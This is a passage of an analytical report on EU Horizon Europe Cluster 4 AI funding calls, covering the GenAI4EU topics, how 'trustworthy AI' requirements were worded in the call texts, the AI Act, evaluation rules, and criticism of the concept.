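| GenAI4EU central Hub | 2025-03-HUMAN-18 | CSA to build a community around generative AI |
| Joint topic with the Virtual Worlds partnership | 2025-03-HUMAN-15 | Shared by two partnerships |
| GenAI4EU Booster | 2025-03-DIGITAL-EMERGING-09 | Cancelled |
| Enhanced learning strategies for general-purpose AI | 2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-07 | RIA, €30 million |
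| GenAI for Africa | 2025-04-HUMAN-08 | €5 million |
| AI foundation models in science | INDUSTRY-2025-01-DIGITAL-61 | RIA |
| Facilitated cooperation for AI in science | INDUSTRY-2025-01-DIGITAL-62 | CSA |

The hub is meant to connect the parts of the initiative. The aim in the call text, in Ideal-ist's *GenAI4EU central Hub (CSA) (AI/Data/Robotics Partnership)*, is a "strong and visible GenAI4EU community". The Commission expected projects on general-purpose AI to dedicate some of their work to cooperating with the hub and with ADRA, the association behind the partnership, according to the topic text on CORDIS, the Commission's database of EU research. It expected the same of projects under the joint topic with the Virtual Worlds partnership.

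AI topics also appeared in a call named after industry. Ideal-ist's *AI Foundation models in science (GenAI4EU) (RIA)* describes a topic for models that speed up research in materials, climate change, pollution and agriculture. The companion coordination action was to connect the scientists who would use the models.

The Commission cancelled the Booster topic while applicants were preparing their bids. Euresearch's *Digital Call Cancelled* explains that parts of the call documents were unclear enough to risk unfair evaluation or legal trouble. The Commission promised to publish a corrected version in the 2026 programme at the earliest opportunity. The cancellation was a serious setback for a programme meant to help Europe catch up in generative AI, and it also hurt applicants who had already formed consortia.

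Proposals in 2025 were as unevenly spread across topics as the year before. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the digital part of Cluster 4, counted 22 proposals for the €30 million on general-purpose AI and 215 for the €5 million on generative AI for Africa. Even if the agency split that €5 million into five grants, it would reject more than 97% of the proposals. The general-purpose AI topic drew nearly as many proposals as the 27 for large models in 2024, which suggests that only a few dozen European consortia consider themselves able to do this kind of work.

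### The successor programme

The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025), adopted on 11 December 2025, is organised by call, starting with one named "Industry". The Commission also changed at least some of the destinations: a funding guide from the Weizmann Institute lists the first as "Leadership in materials and production for Europe". AI remained prominent, and in January 2026 the Commission opened two calls worth €307.3 million in total, the larger of which provides €221.8 million for areas including trustworthy AI services and support for its Apply AI Strategy, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026). That call also funds robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, so AI will receive much less than the full €221.8 million.

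## How were trustworthiness requirements written into the call texts?

The European Commission took the term "trustworthy AI" from ethics guidelines that its High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019. The group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
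2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

In July 2020 the group added ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, a questionnaire for organisations to check their own systems against the seven requirements. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum level of robustness or transparency.

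In Cluster 4, trustworthiness appears in the introduction to the HUMAN destination, in individual topics, and in the rules for all Horizon Europe projects. The topics set the most detailed requirements, mostly in soft wording. The general rules are firmer but much less specific about AI.

### The destination: trust as transparency

In the introduction to HUMAN in its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2021-2022, 7. Digital, Industry and Space* (2021), the European Commission attributes its concern with trust to data breaches, the exploitation of personal data and online disinformation. Citing its February 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, the Commission adds that trust in AI "requires in particular improving transparency (explainability, expected levels of performance)".

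Transparency is only one of the seven requirements, although the Commission extends it here to include information about how well a system performs. For high-risk uses of AI, the White Paper proposed a broader set of legal requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. The Commission nevertheless kept the sentence word for word in its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024, Digital, Industry and Space*.

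The introduction affected applicants because they had to describe a credible pathway to the destination's expected impact, which was human-centred and ethical development of technology. The Commission broke this down into two more specific impacts, inclusiveness and good jobs, without mentioning safety or robustness in either. A team working on AI safety therefore had to present the wider value of its project in terms of inclusion or employment.

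### The topics compared

The table covers seven topics on which the Commission's demands differ most.

| Topic | Main demand concerning trust | Reference to law |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and transparency (2021) | Performance that is guaranteed or verifiable, with confidence levels | The Commission's "regulatory framework" |
| Safe and secure AI network (2021) | Safety and security by design | "Regulations for AI safety", unnamed |
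| Bias (2021) | Standard ways to measure bias and trustworthiness | EU data protection law |
| AI for human empowerment (2022) | Transparency, fairness, accuracy and robustness in systems that work with people | None |
| Explainable and robust AI (2024) | Systems that explain their conclusions and signal their limits | "Rights and obligations" on AI in Europe |
| General-purpose AI (2025) | Models that align with European values | The AI Act, by name |
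| GenAI4EU Booster (2025, cancelled) | "Trustworthy" solutions, with no further detail | None |

The 2021 robustness topic has the most exact requirement. Developers must be able to guarantee or verify a system's level of performance and state how confident one can be in it. Reporting that the system performed well in tests is no longer enough. For example, the makers of a vision system might show with 99% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand under stated conditions. In this passage, the Commission put accuracy, robustness, safety and accountability under "transparency", which makes the destination's narrow definition of trust less restrictive than it looks.

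But only one of the topic's five expected outcomes mentions trustworthy AI, and applicants could choose another, such as "Greener AI". The general part of the scope still calls for trustworthy technology in every research area, so an applicant who ignored trustworthiness would have taken a risk.

For the safe and secure AI network, the Commission drew directly on the 2019 guidelines. The three subjects it suggested closely match the first three of the guidelines' seven requirements. The Commission also wanted the network to work with regulatory sandboxes, where developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

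The bias topic mentions ALTAI in a footnote. According to Ideal-ist's *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)*, which reproduces the call text, the Commission expected projects to develop standard processes for quantifying trustworthiness. These "might include" checks on how representative the data are, tests on different subgroups of people, and participation by those affected. The footnote is attached to this optional list, so applicants did not have to complete the ALTAI questionnaire or use it as a starting point.

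In the 2022 topic on human empowerment, the Commission repeated the wording about guaranteed or verifiable performance and added fairness and "perceived trust", as the text reproduced by Ideal-ist shows. Perceived trust differs from trustworthiness, since a friendly interface may increase people's trust in a system without making it safer. The Commission partly guarded against this by asking for validation of decisions that people and AI reach together. It also allowed projects to use AI to encourage responsible behaviour, but only if they respected human autonomy.

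The 2024 topic came after the rise of generative AI, and in it the Commission more openly acknowledged the limits of what anyone could promise. DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the Commission calls trustworthiness "an unresolved, fundamental scientific challenge". It notes that existing methods normally cannot explain the outputs of generative models, and that these models sometimes invent facts. The Commission no longer demands guaranteed performance and instead asks for systems that recognise when they are outside the conditions in which they work reliably, and tell the user.

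In 2021 the Commission asked projects to help AI meet the requirements of trustworthy AI, based on ethical principles and fundamental rights, "including privacy". It reused this sentence almost unchanged in 2024, but replaced privacy with "critical aspects such as robustness, safety, reliability". These aspects fit the 2024 topic, and data protection law applied to the projects anyway, so the change probably made little practical difference.

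By 2025 explainability had become optional in the topic on general-purpose AI. CORDIS's *Enhanced Learning Strategies for General Purpose AI* lists five research areas and requires projects to address at least one. One area covers explainable AI and trustworthy decision-making, while the others mainly concern better reasoning, learning and adaptation. Every project should still strongly emphasise models that align with European values, "including the AI Act".

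The Booster topic contained the least on trustworthiness. It would have funded competitions in which start-ups built generative AI for aerospace, drug development or telecommunications. CORDIS's *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster (RIA) (AI/Data/Robotics Partnership)* describes three stages, with €250,000 for each of 20 teams and then €2 million for each of four finalists. The organisers would have chosen the judging criteria. The Commission told them to consider efficiency gains when measuring success but did not ask them to measure trustworthiness.

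### Where the AI Act comes in

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, two months before publishing the first work programme, and it entered into force in August 2024. This timing explains most of the differences in the table's last column. In 2021 the Commission could refer only to a planned framework. The 2024 topic appeared in April of that year, after the European Parliament had approved the Act but before the member states had. In that topic, the Commission wrote of AI "aligned with rights and obligations around the use of AI systems in Europe", according to CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*.

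In 2025, the Commission asked projects to align their models with the AI Act, which for some of them went beyond what the law required. The Act exempts AI systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Many prototypes from research and innovation actions would fall under this exemption until someone put them to another use. The request was still sensible advice, since a company that wanted to sell the results would have to comply later.

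### "Must", "should" and "where appropriate"

The word "must" appears in neither the 2021 robustness topic nor the 2024 topic. Under the 2021 topic, projects "should" include tools for testing and auditing "as appropriate", and certification "where relevant". The Commission "encouraged" them to propose standards "where appropriate". These phrases leave applicants to decide whether a measure is appropriate, subject to the evaluators' agreement.

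The Commission did use "must" in other topics, but for different requirements. Applicants to the human-empowerment topic must state which of two research objectives they have chosen. Those working on general-purpose AI must follow the rules on open science, but their models "should" align with the AI Act. Booster applicants must include a draft plan for exploiting their results.

The Commission used stronger wording in a 2022 topic on space technology, in the same work programme as the first AI topics. Applicants to that topic must show that their technologies are free of foreign export restrictions. They must also commit, in both the proposal and the grant agreement, to giving European organisations access to the resulting products for up to four years after the project. The Commission imposed no comparable duty in the AI topics, such as an independent robustness test before a project ends.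 Export restrictions are, however, easier to check than trustworthiness.

An applicant who neglected a requirement worded with "should" would not have been disqualified, but the proposal could have scored lower. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2025, 13. General Annexes*, a draft amendment of the rules common to all calls, treats a proposal as eligible if it matches the topic description "wholly or in part". Evaluators give up to 5 points each for excellence, impact and the quality of implementation. A proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 overall.

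The Commission lists the gender dimension and open science among the aspects covered by these criteria, but not trustworthiness. Trustworthiness counts only through the topic text, because evaluators judge how well a project's objectives and methods fit the topic and how credibly it would lead to the expected outcomes. They give one mark for each criterion, so strong science can make up for a thin treatment of robustness. The default rules for breaking ties also omit trustworthiness. Priority goes first to proposals on neglected aspects of the call, then depends on scores and, if necessary, on gender balance and geographical spread.

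Competition can make a call text's recommendations act more like requirements. In 2024, applicants needed full marks to win a grant for explainable and robust AI, so they might have lost the grant if an evaluator found that they had neglected a single "should". This enforcement is erratic because it depends on how many others apply and which weaknesses the evaluators happen to notice. In a report reproduced by DevelopmentAid, two independent observers rated the evaluation "very good" overall but recommended more consistent scoring procedures.

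### Rules for every project

The firmest obligations apply to all of Horizon Europe. Under the General Annexes, projects must comply with ethical principles and with EU, national and international law, and applicants must complete an ethics self-assessment.

The ethics section of the application form has included a specific question on AI from the start. In the European Commission's *Application Forms* of March 2021, applicants had to state whether their project involved developing, deploying or using AI. If so, they had to explain whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they would address them. In a separate section on security, they had to state whether anyone could misuse the results, for instance for crime, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

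Projects that raise ethics issues go through an ethics review before the Commission authorises funding. Reviewers can add requirements, such as approval from an ethics committee, and these become part of the grant agreement, which gives the review a legal force that the topic wording lacks. But the review usually covers research participants, their personal data and possible harm to them, so a project could pass even if its model often failed, provided nobody was harmed during the project.

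Technical robustness entered the general rules later. In the March 2021 form, applicants had to explain how their methods dealt with environmental harm, gender and open science, but that part did not mention AI. According to the change history in the European Commission's *Application Forms* of November 2022, the Commission added instructions on AI on 8 September 2022. Applicants who planned to use or develop AI then had to demonstrate that it was technically robust, even if they would use it only to analyse data. This requirement came nearly a year after the deadline for the 2021 robustness topic, so only the topic text set robustness requirements for applicants to that topic.

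The Horizon Europe Programme Guide, a handbook for applicants, describes robustness more fully. AI systems should be accurate and reproducible, cope with failures, take account of their social setting and avoid unacceptable harm. Where they can significantly affect people's lives, they should also be able to explain their decisions. These provisions cover much of the 2019 guidelines, but they are again worded as what systems "should" do.

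*PF* (2025), a note for applicants to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, explains that they no longer had to address the technical robustness of AI under the excellence criterion, though they still had to answer the ethics question. These fellowships support individual researchers and have their own work programme, so the change does not show that Cluster 4 dropped the requirement too.

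For most projects, the strongest commitments on trustworthiness are probably the ones applicants wrote themselves. The Commission does not allow significant changes to a proposal's content during grant preparation, and the planned milestones and deliverables go into an annex of the grant agreement. A team that promises a robustness benchmark by month 24 has to deliver it, but one that promises only to "consider" robustness has committed to very little. The Commission can reduce the grant if a team carries out the project improperly.

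### What the 2021 ranking rule favoured

In the 2021 robustness topic, the Commission reserved three places for work on the "intelligence" and autonomy of AI systems and only one for work on transparency. Two more places were open to any area.

If enough proposals passed the thresholds and each grant was around €4 million, autonomy would receive three to five grants (€12–20 million) and transparency one to three (€4–12 million). The third-best autonomy proposal would therefore be funded as long as it passed the thresholds, and the fourth-best transparency proposal would be rejected even if its score was excellent.

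In a topic with "Trustworthy AI" in its title, the Commission guaranteed three times as much funding for making systems more capable and autonomous as for making them easier to understand. It described autonomy as "essential to scale-up deployment", which suggests that wider use of AI was a large part of the aim.

The autonomy area also covers more robust, reliable and safe systems, as well as methods that guarantee how a system will perform. A project on proving that a robot's controller stays within safe limits could fit there. The area is also broad, including learning, symbolic reasoning and combinations of the two, so it might have won three grants without a reserved minimum. The three-to-one ratio in minimum grants therefore does not show that the Commission put capability ahead of trustworthiness by that margin. Finding out how much of the money went to robustness would require reading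 the winning projects' descriptions and results.

### Criticism of the concept

Much of the best-known criticism concerns the 2019 guidelines, but it also applies to the calls that relied on them. In a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague. He complained that the group had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out some uses of AI. He still thought the result was better than anything the United States or China had produced.

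The expert group answered the charge of vagueness mainly with ALTAI, which turned the principles into questions about a particular system. The Commission can also reasonably defend its calls on the grounds that it was paying researchers to find the missing measures. It could hardly have set a minimum level of robustness while funding a network to work out how to quantify it. Common tests were possible, though, and the Commission made some progress towards them. In 2021 projects could largely choose their own indicators, but by 2024 the Commission expected teams to enter shared competitions on robustness and explainability.

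Metzinger's second objection was that "trustworthy AI" is a marketing story. He argued that only people can be trustworthy and that industry was using the ethics debate to delay regulation. The guidelines respond to the first part by applying trustworthiness to the people and processes around a system as well as to the technology. The AI Act has since weakened the second part, because ethics did not replace binding law. As a criticism of funding, the objection is fair for the Booster topic, where "trustworthy" added no visible requirement. It is much less fair for the topics on bias and on safe and secure AI, which set out concrete research tasks.

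A third criticism is that the EU values trust mainly because it helps to sell AI. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argued that the Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks, and that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves. The calls are open to the same criticism. In 2021 the Commission described trustworthy AI as "key for acceptance" in a topic whose title referred to boosting industrial competitiveness, and it named European autonomy in AI as the objective of the whole heading.

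The Commission has long maintained that the two aims support each other. When it presented the guidelines in 2019, its vice-president Andrus Ansip said that ethics was not a luxury or an add-on, and that society had to trust technology to benefit fully from it. This is plausible for hospitals or power grids, where buyers have good reason to demand proof that a system works. It is less convincing where a more explainable system performs worse, because a competitor can then gain by leaving out explainability. In the 2024 topic, the Commission accepted that robustness and explainability might come with "an acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency", but left applicants to decide how large a loss was acceptable.
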